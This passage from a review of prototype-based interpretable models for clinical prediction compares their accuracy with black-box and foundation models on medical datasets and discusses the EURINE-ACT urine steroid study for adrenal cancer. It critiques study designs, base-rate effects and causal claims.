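| MEDIC | 0.6889 | 1.0000 | 0.7367 |

MEDIC came first on cirrhosis, tied for first on kidney disease, and came fourth of five on diabetes. Most of these differences amount to a few patients. A model that correctly identifies 70% of the 268 people with diabetes and 77% of the 500 without it has a g-mean of 0.734. Identifying two more people with diabetes would raise that score by 0.004, which equals MEDIC's lead over the decision tree. XGBoost's lead over MEDIC is equivalent to identifying four or five more.

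The kidney dataset is too easy to show differences in accuracy between the models. One mistake among the 43 patients in the smaller class gives a g-mean of about 0.988, so the two models that fell short of a perfect score may have made only one error each. The public version of the dataset has 400 patients, many with missing values, so Karolczak and Stefanowski probably kept only the complete records, though real hospital data would rarely be so complete.

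The cirrhosis scores are harder to interpret, and all of them are probably too high because of the leaked follow-up time. The smallest of the three outcome classes, liver transplants, has only 19 patients. In five-fold cross-validation, each test group has only three or four of them, so one changed prediction moves the share of transplant patients classified correctly in that group by 33 or 25 percentage points. Karolczak and Stefanowski define the g-mean for two classes and do not explain how they applied it to three, so readers can't tell whether MEDIC recognized most of the transplant patients or hardly any.

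The way the models were tuned is a problem for all three tables. For each model, the paper tried 100 combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest g-mean in five-fold cross-validation. It describes no separate test set, so the published scores seem to be the same ones used to choose the settings. Choosing the best of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 100 settings were equally good and luck moved each score independently by a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score would be about 0.025 too high on average, while MEDIC's lead over XGBoost on cirrhosis is only 0.005.

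All five models benefited from this selection, but perhaps not equally. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend adjusting MEDIC's penalties by hand before the automatic search, which gives MEDIC extra tuning. Nested cross-validation would solve the problem by choosing the settings in inner rounds and testing them in outer rounds, on patients whose data were not used to choose the settings.

The reported results also don't include the spread across the five test groups or any figures for logistic regression, the standard simple model in medicine, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. MEDIC appears to perform about as well as familiar black-box models on small tables, but the results are too uncertain to show that it outperforms any of them.

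### ProtoNAM on intensive-care records

Xiong and colleagues tested ProtoNAM on much larger medical tables. MIMIC-II has 24,508 records with 17 features, and MIMIC-III has 27,348 records with 57 features. They compared it with models including logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Like ProtoNAM, EBM adds up one curve per feature, but it builds the curves from many small decision trees. The pairwise versions of these models also include the joint effects of two features.

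| Model | AUROC on MIMIC-II | AUROC on MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.796 ± 0.012 | 0.772 ± 0.009 |
| EBM | 0.835 ± 0.011 | 0.809 ± 0.004 |
| Neural additive model, without prototypes | 0.834 ± 0.013 | 0.813 ± 0.003 |
| ProtoNAM | 0.834 ± 0.012 | 0.814 ± 0.003 |
| Pairwise EBM | 0.848 ± 0.012 | 0.821 ± 0.004 |
| Pairwise neural additive model | 0.843 ± 0.012 | 0.825 ± 0.006 |
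| Pairwise ProtoNAM | 0.849 ± 0.012 | 0.820 ± 0.006 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 ± 0.012 | 0.819 ± 0.004 |
| ProtoNAM with all combinations (not readable) | 0.849 ± 0.012 | 0.829 ± 0.006 |

ProtoNAM and the EBM are practically equal in accuracy. The larger of the two differences, on MIMIC-III, is 0.005, which means that one model correctly orders about five more pairs of patients in every 1,000.

The spreads are standard deviations across five test groups. Every model was tested on the same groups, and a difficult group tends to lower all the scores. The differences between models may therefore vary less than the spreads suggest, but Xiong and colleagues do not report how much the differences varied.

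On both datasets, the ordinary neural additive model scored within 0.001 of ProtoNAM, so the prototypes made no visible difference. This is unsurprising on MIMIC-III, where ProtoNAM used only one prototype per feature, which had no effect. ProtoNAM's results are good evidence that additive models can predict well, but weak evidence that prototypes help them do so.

### ProtoGate on gene tables

Jiang and colleagues compared ProtoGate with 16 other methods on seven datasets, each with thousands of genes and between 62 and 200 samples. (Their text gives a maximum of 197, but three of the datasets have 200.) They repeated five-fold cross-validation five times and chose each model's settings using patients outside the test group, which is sounder than the procedure described for MEDIC. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for ProtoGate and three other methods. Lasso is a linear model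 with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

| Task | Samples | ProtoGate | Plain neural network | Lasso | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 62 | 84.0 ± 9.8 | 80.0 ± 8.7 | 79.4 ± 10.2 | 72.6 ± 12.6 |
| Prostate cancer | 102 | 90.6 ± 5.7 | 87.2 ± 7.4 | 91.2 ± 6.4 | 82.6 ± 10.2 |
| Toxicity | 171 | 92.3 ± 5.7 | 94.5 ± 4.3 | 91.9 ± 6.0 | 70.1 ± 7.9 |
| Lung cancer | 197 | 93.4 ± 6.4 | 96.5 ± 2.7 | 94.5 ± 4.4 | 86.6 ± 8.7 |
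| Breast cancer relapse | 200 | 60.4 ± 7.6 | 57.9 ± 9.6 | 58.6 ± 9.2 | 58.1 ± 8.7 |
| Breast cancer subtype | 200 | 96.0 ± 3.9 | 96.2 ± 2.6 | 95.2 ± 2.8 | 92.7 ± 5.4 |
| Two-year survival | 200 | 61.2 ± 6.5 | 60.2 ± 7.2 | 57.0 ± 5.2 | 55.9 ± 7.0 |
| Mean rank among 17 | | 2.00 | 3.86 | 5.00 | 11.71 |

ProtoGate had a mean rank of 2.00 and never ranked below third, but ranks don't show how large the differences are. Averaged over the seven tables, it was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the plain network and 1.5 points more accurate than Lasso, while the standard deviation between its own runs was 4 to 10 points. It was more accurate than the plain network on four tables and less accurate on three. On the relapse and survival tables, no method got much above 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

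ProtoGate beat ordinary nearest neighbours on every dataset, so learning which genes to compare helps. Lasso beat XGBoost on every dataset. When a dataset has thousands of columns and few patients, a powerful black-box model may be easier to beat than a linear one, and ProtoGate's margin over Lasso is small.

Jiang and colleagues compared ProtoGate with simple linear models, including ridge regression, a form of logistic regression that keeps all its weights small. Ridge regression had a mean rank of 6.71. Of the three prototype networks, only MEDIC was not compared with simple linear models. None of these experiments compared any of the three with tabular foundation models.

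### The most accurate models in 2026

A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A hospital gives the model a table of past patients with known outcomes and a new patient's record, and the model predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists medical applications of the TabPFN family, including early detection of pancreatic cancer. Early versions handled only small tables, but TabPFN-3 accepts up to one million training rows, according to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*.

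These models now lead the general rankings. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes October 2026 leaderboards for BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes 98 classification tables from many fields. The leaderboards use Elo ratings, a system from chess. A model's expected share of wins against another is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400)), where *g* is its lead in rating points, so a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win on about 91% of tables.

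| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,405 | 93% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,377 | 92% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,143 | 75% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,109 | 72% |
| Random forest | 962 | 52% |
| Linear model | 949 | – |

The last four rows show versions that combine several tuned models. The foundation models are improving quickly. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, had a rating of 1,233 on the same tables, 144 points below its successor.

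These ratings are a limited measure of how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. They count how often a model wins but not by how much, so a consistent lead of 0.001 would look the same as a consistent lead of 0.1. Also, the only models on this leaderboard that a person can easily read are the linear ones. The 41 methods don't include the EBM, MEDIC, ProtoNAM or ProtoGate. Additive models with curves did much better than logistic regression on the intensive-care data, so the loss in accuracy is probably smaller than the linear model's low rating suggests.

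The ranking of models is also less settled on clinical tables. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, included eight clinical datasets in their tests. XGBoost outperformed TabPFN-3 on MIMIC-III and eICU, the two large intensive-care databases, but did worse on the diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer tables. Users normally average several predictions from a foundation model, but Cannistraci and Vogt mostly did not, which may have put these models at a disadvantage. There was also no clear winner among the leading models on the biomedical tables of Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues.

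Matching a random forest does not show that a prototype network is as accurate as the best available black box. A hospital with a small dataset should therefore include a recent TabPFN-type model in its comparison, and one with tens of thousands of records should include boosted trees as well.

### When readable models fall behind

The ProtoNAM experiments compare models of increasing complexity on the same data, which shows where a simple model loses accuracy. On MIMIC-II, logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.796. Allowing a curve for each feature raises it to about 0.834, and adding pairs of features raises it to 0.849. Allowing every combination of features doesn't raise it further. On MIMIC-III, the AUROC is 0.772 for logistic regression, 0.814 with a curve for each feature, 0.825 for the best pairwise model, and 0.829 with every combination of features.

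Logistic regression therefore does worse on these tables mainly because it fits a straight line to each variable. A curve can show that both low and high potassium are dangerous, which a single weight cannot, and a doctor can still read it. If pairwise models count as readable, the gap between the best readable model and the best opaque one is zero on MIMIC-II and 0.004 on MIMIC-III.

The gap can be much larger when features matter mainly in combination. The clearest example in these experiments comes from a non-medical dataset of house prices. Adding feature pairs cut ProtoNAM's error from 0.553 to 0.438, partly because a location depends on latitude and longitude together. This was slightly lower than XGBoost's error of 0.443.

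Cannistraci and Vogt's experiments support the same conclusion. They replaced most of the main layers in foundation models with a single linear step. For TabPFN-3, replacing 23 of 24 layers lowered AUROC on MIMIC-III by only 0.009. The largest average loss among six of the models was 0.128, on an artificial puzzle in which a case is positive when exactly two of six features have a particular value. No sum of separate feature effects can express this rule. These results suggest that many real tables need less complex computation than the puzzle, though simplifying a network this way doesn't make it readable.

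Sample size matters because a flexible model needs enough cases to tell a real interaction from a coincidence. XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.048 on 24,508 intensive-care records, but lost to Lasso on all seven gene tables, which had 62 to 200 samples. The datasets also differ in other ways, so sample size may not fully explain these results.

More features make it harder for a model to be both readable and accurate. A pairwise model with the 17 features of MIMIC-II has 136 possible pairs, which a reader could look through with some patience. With the 57 features of MIMIC-III, there are 1,596. Lasso can reduce thousands of genes to a short list, but if the outcome depends on many genes that each have a small effect, a short list will miss some of them.

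### What earlier reviews found

The best-known review of this question, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), predates all three prototype networks. It collected 71 clinical prediction studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods, mainly decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

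Much of machine learning's apparent advantage may therefore have come from poor testing, such as choosing a model's settings on the same patients used to score it. But the review did not show that the methods are always equally accurate. Its 95% confidence interval for the low-bias comparisons allows an average difference of about 0.03 in either direction around an AUROC of 0.75. The review also came before tabular foundation models, and boosted trees were not among the most common methods in the studies it covered.

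In a later review of models for acute kidney injury, Song and colleagues (2021) found that logistic regression and machine learning had about the same average AUROC, although boosted trees did better than the other machine-learning methods. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2021) examined 152 studies of clinical prediction models built with machine learning and judged 87% of the analyses to have a high risk of bias.

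These reviews are still a useful warning about weak comparisons, but their ranking of methods is out of date. In the intensive-care results, logistic regression trailed by nearly 0.05 in AUROC on a large table, and newer models beat boosted trees on the 2026 leaderboards. MEDIC's evaluation has some of the weaknesses the reviewers criticized, including a small sample and no separate test set.

### The Rashomon-set argument

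One reason to expect accurate readable models is that many different models often predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest possible:

*R*(θ) = {*f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + θ}

Here *L* is the error, *f** is the best model of the kind being considered, and θ is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. If the best model is wrong for 15% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong for at most 16%.

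*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives conditions under which this set must contain a simple model. In a simplified version of the argument, each model is a point in space, and similar models are close together.

1. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ.
2. Suppose every model, simple or complex, has a simple model within a distance of δ.
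3. The model at the centre of the ball then has a simple model within δ of it.
4. That simple model is inside the ball, so it belongs to the Rashomon set and is accurate enough.

The first condition is more likely to hold when outcomes are noisy. Two patients with identical laboratory results may have different outcomes because of an infection or an accident that the table doesn't record. No model can predict these differences, so fine detail adds little and many rougher models do nearly as well. The second condition is more plausible when the columns have a clear meaning, as bilirubin and age do. It is much less plausible for raw X-ray pixels, because no short rule about individual pixels comes close to the accuracy of a good image classifier.

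Researchers can rarely measure the Rashomon set directly, because there are too many possible models. They often look instead for very different methods reaching similar accuracy, which is an indirect sign. The intensive-care data and the biomedical tables of Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues both show this pattern. But the scores may be similar only because the test was too small to reveal a difference. On a table of 62 patients, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so models whose true accuracy differs by several points can get similar scores.

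The argument shows that a readable model exists under certain conditions, but it doesn't provide a way to find one, and searching for the best short rule can take an impractical amount of computing time. Also, two models that are each right for 90% of patients can disagree about up to 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different patients. Replacing a black box with an equally accurate readable model could therefore change the prediction for many patients and increase mistakes in a particular group.

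MEDIC's scores are also weaker evidence than they seem that the Rashomon set contains a model people can understand, because MEDIC's accuracy depends partly on an encoder that doctors can't read. An accurate EBM is better evidence for this claim.

### What prototypes cost

Comparing patients by their original features usually makes predictions much less accurate. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, logistic regression beat ordinary nearest neighbours on all nine clinical classification datasets. On four of them, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, which may point to a problem with the setup. On the other five, logistic regression's AUROC was higher by 0.008 to 0.151.

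Learning a better space in which to compare cases removes most of this disadvantage. ModernNCA, a neural network, learns an embedding and predicts from the training cases nearest to the new one. In the original ranking of *TabArena* (2025), a general benchmark, it had an Elo rating of 1,435, compared with 1,446 for XGBoost. In the October 2026 ranking that Cheng and colleagues published, it was slightly ahead, at 1,368 against 1,359. The ratings are for tuned versions that combine several models.

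Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that an even simpler rule works. They averaged each class's final embeddings from a foundation model called TabICLv2 to make one prototype per class, then assigned each new case to the nearest prototype. Across 49 tables, this was 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the complete model. A vote among the five nearest training cases reached 85.6%, so a hospital could in principle show doctors the five real patients who determine a prediction and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

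On the embeddings of TabPFNv2, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 52.3% with the same prototype rule, so the result depends on how the network arranges its cases. Biloš and colleagues present these rules as descriptions of the models' behaviour rather than of their internal computation. If a hospital used the rule itself to make predictions, the last step would really be based on the nearest cases, but the embedding would be as opaque as before.

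How much accuracy a prototype model loses depends mainly on whether it compares inputs with prototypes in a latent space or in the original features. The loss can be about one percentage point in a good latent space, but with the faithfulness problems that affect MEDIC. A doctor can check a comparison made in the original features, but the model then needs learned weights like those of GMLVQ to avoid the poor results of ordinary nearest neighbours.

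Prototype networks are harder to justify over simpler interpretable models than over black boxes, because the simpler models offer similar accuracy. MEDIC beat a single decision tree by 0.033 on cirrhosis, 0.011 on kidney disease and 0.004 on diabetes, but it has not been compared with an EBM or logistic regression. ProtoNAM matches the EBM, and ProtoGate beats Lasso by 1.5 points on average. None of these results gives a hospital a strong reason to choose a prototype network for its accuracy alone. The choice would have to depend on whether doctors find comparisons with cases more useful than curves or weights.

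Training logistic regression on the same zeros and ones that MEDIC produces after binning would directly test MEDIC's prototypes. Both models would lose the same information about exact laboratory values, so with nested cross-validation and without the follow-up time, any remaining difference would show what MEDIC's masks, encoder and prototypes add to the predictions. Running an EBM and a current TabPFN model on the same splits would also show how much less accurate MEDIC is than the best readable and opaque alternatives.

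## Prototype classifiers tested on patient cohorts

The accuracy figures in the previous section come from existing datasets that researchers split into training and test groups. It is a stronger test to try a finished model on newly recruited patients. Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) did this in the EURINE-ACT study, *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*, with a prototype classifier designed to detect a rare cancer.

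### A urine test for adrenal cancer

The adrenal glands sit above the kidneys and make steroid hormones such as cortisol. About 5% of CT and MRI scans that show these glands reveal an unexpected mass. Most of these masses are adenomas, which are benign, but a few are adrenocortical carcinomas, which doctors can cure only if they find and remove them early. Doctors often can't tell the two apart on a scan, so some patients have surgery they don't need. Of the 563 participants in the EURINE-ACT study who had an adrenal mass removed, 245 would not have needed the operation.

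Carcinomas tend to produce an unusual mixture of steroids. Bancos and colleagues measured 15 steroids in urine collected over 24 hours and used GMLVQ, which learns how much weight to give each feature in the distance to a prototype. It was trained on 139 earlier patients, 40 with carcinoma and 99 with adenoma. The model scored each new patient by their distances to the carcinoma and adenoma prototypes, and two cut-offs divided the scores into low, moderate and high risk.

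Between 2011 and 2016, 21 specialist centres recruited 2,169 adults with a newly discovered adrenal mass. The researchers later excluded all 101 participants from seven centres that had favoured large, suspicious masses. A median of 35% of participants at those centres had carcinoma, compared with 3.9% at the others. Excluding them made the evaluation harder, because a positive result is more often right when the disease is common, although excluding patients after recruitment can be a warning sign in other studies. The analysis also left out 51 people whose samples were lost or spoiled. That left 2,017 people, of whom 98 had carcinoma.

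| Urine result | Carcinoma | Other masses | Share with carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 83 | 157 | 34.6% |
| Moderate risk | 13 | 655 | 1.9% |
| Low risk | 2 | 1,107 | 0.2% |

The AUROC was 0.946 (95% confidence interval 0.922 to 0.969). A high-risk result appeared in 83 of the 98 carcinomas (84.7%) and in 157 of the 1,919 other masses (8.2%). The positive predictive value was low, at 34.6% (83/240), because the other masses outnumbered carcinomas by about 20 to 1.

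Bancos and colleagues chose the cut-offs so that more than 65% of high-risk patients and between 10% and 65% of moderate-risk patients would have carcinoma. The real shares were far lower, probably because 29% of the training patients had carcinoma, compared with 4.9% of the new ones. A high-risk result was 10.4 times as common in patients with carcinoma as in those without it. Multiplying the odds of carcinoma by 10.4 gives high-risk patients an 81% probability of carcinoma in the training group, where the odds were 40 to 99, but 35% in the new group, where they were 98 to 1,919. At a hospital where only 2% of adrenal masses were carcinomas, the probability would be about 17%. The classifier ranked patients very well, but the probability of carcinoma after a high-risk result depends on how common carcinoma is where the classifier is used.

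### Adding tumour size and a scan

Doctors would not normally rely on the urine result alone. Bancos and colleagues combined it with the tumour's size and its appearance on a scan, usually CT. A tumour counted as suspicious on CT if its density was above 20 Hounsfield units or too uneven to measure.

| Suspicious result on | Carcinoma | Other masses | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
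| Size (4 cm or more) | 96 | 392 | 19.7% |
| Scan | 97 | 396 | 19.7% |
| Urine | 83 | 157 | 34.6% |
| Size and scan | 95 | 152 | 38.5% |
| Size and urine | 82 | 46 | 64.1% |
| Scan and urine | 82 | 43 | 65.6% |
| All three | 81 | 25 | 76.4% |

Hospitals already measure tumour size and do scans, so the classifier's practical contribution is what the urine result adds to them. Adding it removed 127 of 152 false alarms, but also moved 14 carcinomas out of the most suspicious group, 12 because the urine result was moderate and two because it was low. Of the 71 people with a large, suspicious-looking tumour and a low-risk urine result, two (2.8%) had carcinoma. A surgeon might reasonably wait and repeat the scan for such a patient, but could not rule out cancer.

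The diagnoses were less certain for benign masses. Pathologists examined tissue from 91 of the 98 carcinomas but from only 21% of the adenomas. The other adenomas were judged benign because the mass had not grown after six months or because at least a year of clinical follow-up had revealed no problem. Bancos and colleagues didn't report results for another classifier using the same 15 steroids, so the study can't show whether GMLVQ beats logistic regression on this task.

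### Cancers without a prototype

Another 65 participants had a different kind of malignant tumour. The urine test rated seven of them high risk, 28 moderate and 30 low, while scans were suspicious in 63 of the 65.

The model had prototypes only for carcinoma and adenoma, so it classified every tumour by its resemblance to one or the other. A low-risk result was correct in the narrow sense that these patients did not have adrenocortical carcinoma, but a doctor who read "low risk" as "benign" would have missed a cancer in 30 people.

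Adding prototypes for other cancers might not fix this. A tumour that makes no steroids can leave the urine looking normal, and the patient's measurements would then be close to the adenoma prototype. A rule that refuses to classify unusual patients would probably miss such a case too, because the 15 measurements would not be unusual. The information needed to recognise the case is in the scan, which the classifier was not given.

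### A test of the score, not of the explanation

The laboratory analysed the urine after each centre had finished its routine tests, without knowing the diagnosis, and did not send the results to the centres. This kept the score from influencing who had surgery or how closely doctors followed a patient. No treating doctor acted on the score or saw the prototypes and steroid weights behind it, so a black box that gave the same 2,017 scores would have produced the same results.

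Many of the same researchers did use a black box for a related problem. In *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Novel Tool* (2019), Chortis, Bancos and colleagues trained a random forest on 19 urinary steroids to detect carcinoma that had returned after surgery. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 81%. Three experts who read the steroid profiles caught 50% to 72% of recurrences by the time a scan showed them, or 69% to 92% when they also had a sample from before the operation. The random forest's figures may be too high, because the 291 urine samples came from only 71 patients. Chortis and colleagues don't say whether they kept each patient's samples together during cross-validation. If they didn't, the model could have been tested on patients whose other samples it was trained on.

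Measuring the benefit to patients would take a different study. Researchers could randomly choose which centres receive the urine results, then compare the number of unnecessary operations and the delay before cancer surgery between the two groups. A third group could receive the prototypes and weights along with the score, to test whether the explanation adds any benefit.

### What guidelines and laboratories have done since

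Urine steroid testing is now part of ordinary care in some places. A commercial version went on sale in January 2020, eight months before the EURINE-ACT results appeared, according to Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Adrenal Mass Panel, 24 Hour, Urine* (2020). The laboratory's current catalogue describes a test that combines 25 steroids with the patient's age and sex, the tumour's size and CT density, how doctors found it, and any signs of excess hormones. The test gives separate probabilities for adrenocortical carcinoma, other cancers and benign masses. This addresses the gap in EURINE-ACT, although the catalogue warns that the estimate for other cancers may be less accurate. The catalogue doesn't name the algorithm, so the test's use is not evidence that hospitals have adopted a prototype model.

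*European Society of Endocrinology clinical practice guidelines* (Fassnacht, Tsagarakis and colleagues, 2023) calls urine steroid metabolomics "a promising alternative, where available" for masses that a first CT scan leaves unclear. It notes that the method has been validated in very few laboratories and can't identify other cancers. One passage gives the urine test a positive predictive value of 76.4%, but that figure is for all three tests combined. The real probability after a high-risk urine result alone is 34.6%, so a doctor who used the guideline's figure would overestimate it more than twofold.

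Mayo Clinic's *Metabolic steroid profiling improves detection of adrenocortical carcinoma in indeterminate adrenal masses* (2026) describes urine profiling as routine there for unclear masses. Surgeons use the result to help choose between open surgery, which improves survival if the mass is a carcinoma, and a less invasive operation. Other hospitals often lack access to the test, and collecting urine for a full day is awkward. According to *Influence of sex and functional status*, the share of incomplete collections can reach 30% or more. Mayo Clinic therefore also points to a newer three-steroid blood test, which would be easier to offer widely but is less comprehensive.

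### ProtoPal on health-checkup records

ProtoPal is designed for prevention. Rana and colleagues trained it on the first recorded checkups of 92,174 people who visited Kurashiki Central Hospital in Japan between 2012 and 2022. The records include laboratory results, medical history, medication, and answers to questions about diet, exercise, alcohol, smoking and sleep.

The risk scores from GTLVQ, whose prototypes are learned surfaces instead of points, had a higher AUROC than those from Cox regression for 12 of 17 diseases. Cox regression is a standard survival model that uses a weighted sum of people's features to estimate how quickly they develop a disease. The table shows five of those 12 diseases and all five for which GTLVQ had the lower AUROC.

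| Disease | Cox regression | GTLVQ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other inflammatory liver diseases | 0.629 | 0.709 | +0.080 |
| Angina | 0.692 | 0.771 | +0.079 |
| Liver fibrosis and cirrhosis | 0.753 | 0.825 | +0.072 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.817 | 0.855 | +0.038 |
| High blood pressure | 0.795 | 0.801 | +0.006 |
| Heart attack | 0.779 | 0.774 | −0.005 |
| Alcoholic liver disease | 0.960 | 0.936 | −0.024 |
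| Chronic kidney disease | 0.807 | 0.751 | −0.056 |
| Cardiomyopathy | 0.880 | 0.800 | −0.080 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 0.830 | 0.710 | −0.120 |

Across all 17 diseases, GTLVQ's average lead was 0.013. It won 12 of the 17 comparisons, but if each were a fair coin toss, it would win at least 12 about 7% of the time. Rana and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't report how many people had each disease. These omissions matter most for rare conditions such as subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. If the test data included only 20 cases, an AUROC of 0.77 would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a gap of 0.12 could partly be due to chance.

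Rana and colleagues also don't compare GTLVQ with a black-box model. GTLVQ can fit curved relationships that an ordinary Cox model misses, so boosted trees or an EBM might have improved on Cox regression by as much or more. They also don't say whether they removed people who already had a disease at their first checkup. If they kept them, the question about diabetes medication would nearly reveal the diabetes outcome, much as follow-up time revealed the outcome in MEDIC's cirrhosis data.

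The prototypes helped explain some of the model's mistakes. The diabetes prototypes had higher HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, than the healthy prototypes. People with diabetes whom the model missed tended to have HbA1c values like those of the healthy prototypes, so a doctor can quickly see a plausible reason for the error.

### Why a simulated fall in risk is not a causal estimate

ProtoPal also shows people how their risk might change if they lived differently. It finds the nearest healthy prototype and copies that prototype's habits into the person's record. A second network, trained on people near the prototype, then fills in laboratory values to match the new habits, and ProtoPal recalculates the risk. For one artificial person, copying all the habits lowered the diabetes score from 91.4% to 47.0%.

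A separate planner adds habits one at a time. Rana and colleagues published this plan for what they describe as the same person:

| Step | Diabetes score | Simulated HbA1c |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93.4% | 6.2 |
| Eat breakfast | 88.0% | 6.0 |
| Also eat slowly | 81.2% | 5.9 |
| Also avoid drinking | 57.4% | 5.8 |

The two examples aren't quite consistent. Their starting scores differ by two points, and three changes lowered HbA1c to 5.8, while copying the healthy prototype's whole lifestyle lowered it only to 6.0.

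The larger problem is that the model learned which habits and diseases occur together, not what happens when someone changes a habit. Suppose breakfast has no effect on diabetes. Among 1,000 day workers, 80% eat breakfast and 5% have diabetes, and among 1,000 night workers, 20% eat breakfast and 15% have diabetes. Overall, 7% of breakfast eaters have diabetes, compared with 13% of people who skip breakfast. A model trained without data on shifts would predict that starting to eat breakfast cuts the risk from 13% to 7%, but a night worker who started eating breakfast would still have a 15% risk.

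Cause and effect can also run the other way, since some people change their diet or stop drinking because a doctor has found a problem. The simulated laboratory values don't resolve this, because they are typical of people who already have the copied habits and are not a forecast for this person. The percentages are also not calibrated probabilities, so even if the predicted direction were correct, the size of the benefit would be unknown.

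A randomized trial of the recommended changes would be the best test. Researchers could first run a simpler check on the hospital's own data, because many participants came back for further checkups. They could find people who started eating breakfast or stopped drinking between visits and compare their later HbA1c with ProtoPal's simulation. Other changes in these people's lives could still bias the comparison, but it would reveal large errors in the simulation.

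### Records with many visits

Some health-record networks use prototypes to improve an opaque model instead of replacing it. PPN, by Yu and colleagues, reads the history of each laboratory test with a recurrent network, which processes visits in order. It then measures how similar the patient is to each prototype, or typical patient, uses these similarities to reweight the patient's embedding, and predicts from the result. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that predicts from the similarities alone, which is closer to a true prototype model. The table gives AUROC.

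| Data and outcome | Patients | Best other model | PPN | Similarities alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure, death | 662 | 0.830 | 0.848 | 0.765 |
| Intensive care, sepsis | 40,336 | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| MIMIC-III, death in hospital | 21,139 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.849 |

On the kidney data, using only the similarities to typical patients lowered AUROC by 0.083. Much of PPN's accuracy on this data therefore comes from information that the typical patients don't capture, and a doctor who saw only the closest one would get a small part of the reason for the prediction. On the sepsis data, AUROC fell by just 0.006, and the simpler version still beat every competing model. The designers could have based the sepsis predictions directly on typical patients with almost no loss of accuracy.

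*ProtoEHR* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moves further from the original idea. It uses diagnosis, procedure and prescription codes from two hospital databases, with 5,453 patients in MIMIC-III and 51,473 in the newer MIMIC-IV, to predict death, readmission within 30 days, length of stay, diagnoses and suitable drugs. For death, its AUROC was 0.714 on MIMIC-III and 0.892 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.685 and 0.888 for the best competing model. The difference on MIMIC-IV is well within the standard deviation of 0.013.

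ProtoEHR has prototypes for codes, visits and patients, but they are randomly initialized vectors that are never replaced with real cases. The model combines them with embeddings from other networks, including a transformer. Removing the patient prototypes lowered AUROC for predicting death on MIMIC-IV from 0.892 to 0.863, but by no more than 0.007 for the other four tasks. *PRISM* (2023) also uses prototype patients in a supporting role, to compensate for missing data.

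ProtoEHR's prototypes are not directly readable, so Cai and colleagues listed the most common diagnoses and procedures among the 300 patients for whom the model relied most on each one. One prototype that mattered more for long stays was linked to heart surgery, and one that mattered more for short stays was linked to unexplained chest pain and routine chest X-rays. These descriptions make sense, but they are post-hoc explanations of the prototypes.

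## What clinicians do with explanations and what regulators require

The EURINE-ACT study tested a prototype model's scores, but not whether the model's explanations change doctors' decisions. Supporters of prototypes expect them to help because people often reason from typical examples. However, most experiments with doctors have tested feature attributions or used medical images.

### Why prototypes might suit doctors

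In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski start from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's argument that people categorize things by comparing them with a typical member. Doctors do something similar with illness scripts, mental pictures of how a disease usually presents. A doctor who sees yellow skin, a swollen abdomen and confusion may think of liver failure before weighing any single sign. Prototypes suit this way of reasoning better than lists of feature weights, which doctors have to add up in their heads.

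Their second argument is that people can hold about seven items in memory at once, by a well-known estimate, and a chart with dozens of attributions far exceeds that. A prototypical part that combines three laboratory ranges into one familiar pattern would count as one item instead of three.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also expect that a doctor who sees that the patient does not resemble the prototype will stop and check the prediction. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for devices that interrupt a quick judgement. Experiments have found that these devices reduce overreliance on AI, although people like using them less.

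MEDIC shows how each argument can fail. The five prototypes listed for the cirrhosis patient contain 34 conditions, more than twice the 15 numbers in a SHAP chart for the same patient. Grouping the conditions makes them easier to remember only if the doctor already knows the pattern, and few doctors will recognize "SGOT from 80 to 144 with triglycerides of 172 or more". A mismatch is a useful warning only if it is more common when the model is wrong. Because MEDIC compares embeddings, a visible mismatch may also occur when the prediction is correct.

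People who judge by resemblance also tend to forget how common each category is. In EURINE-ACT, about 65% of patients with a high-risk result did not have carcinoma, even though their steroid levels resembled the carcinoma prototype.

Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that the cognitive benefits are "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings". They did not test MEDIC's explanations on doctors, and their paper on it leaves "rigorous user studies with physicians" to future research.

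### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

| Outcome | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Liking | How clear or useful people say an explanation is |
| Understanding | Whether people can predict what the model will do |
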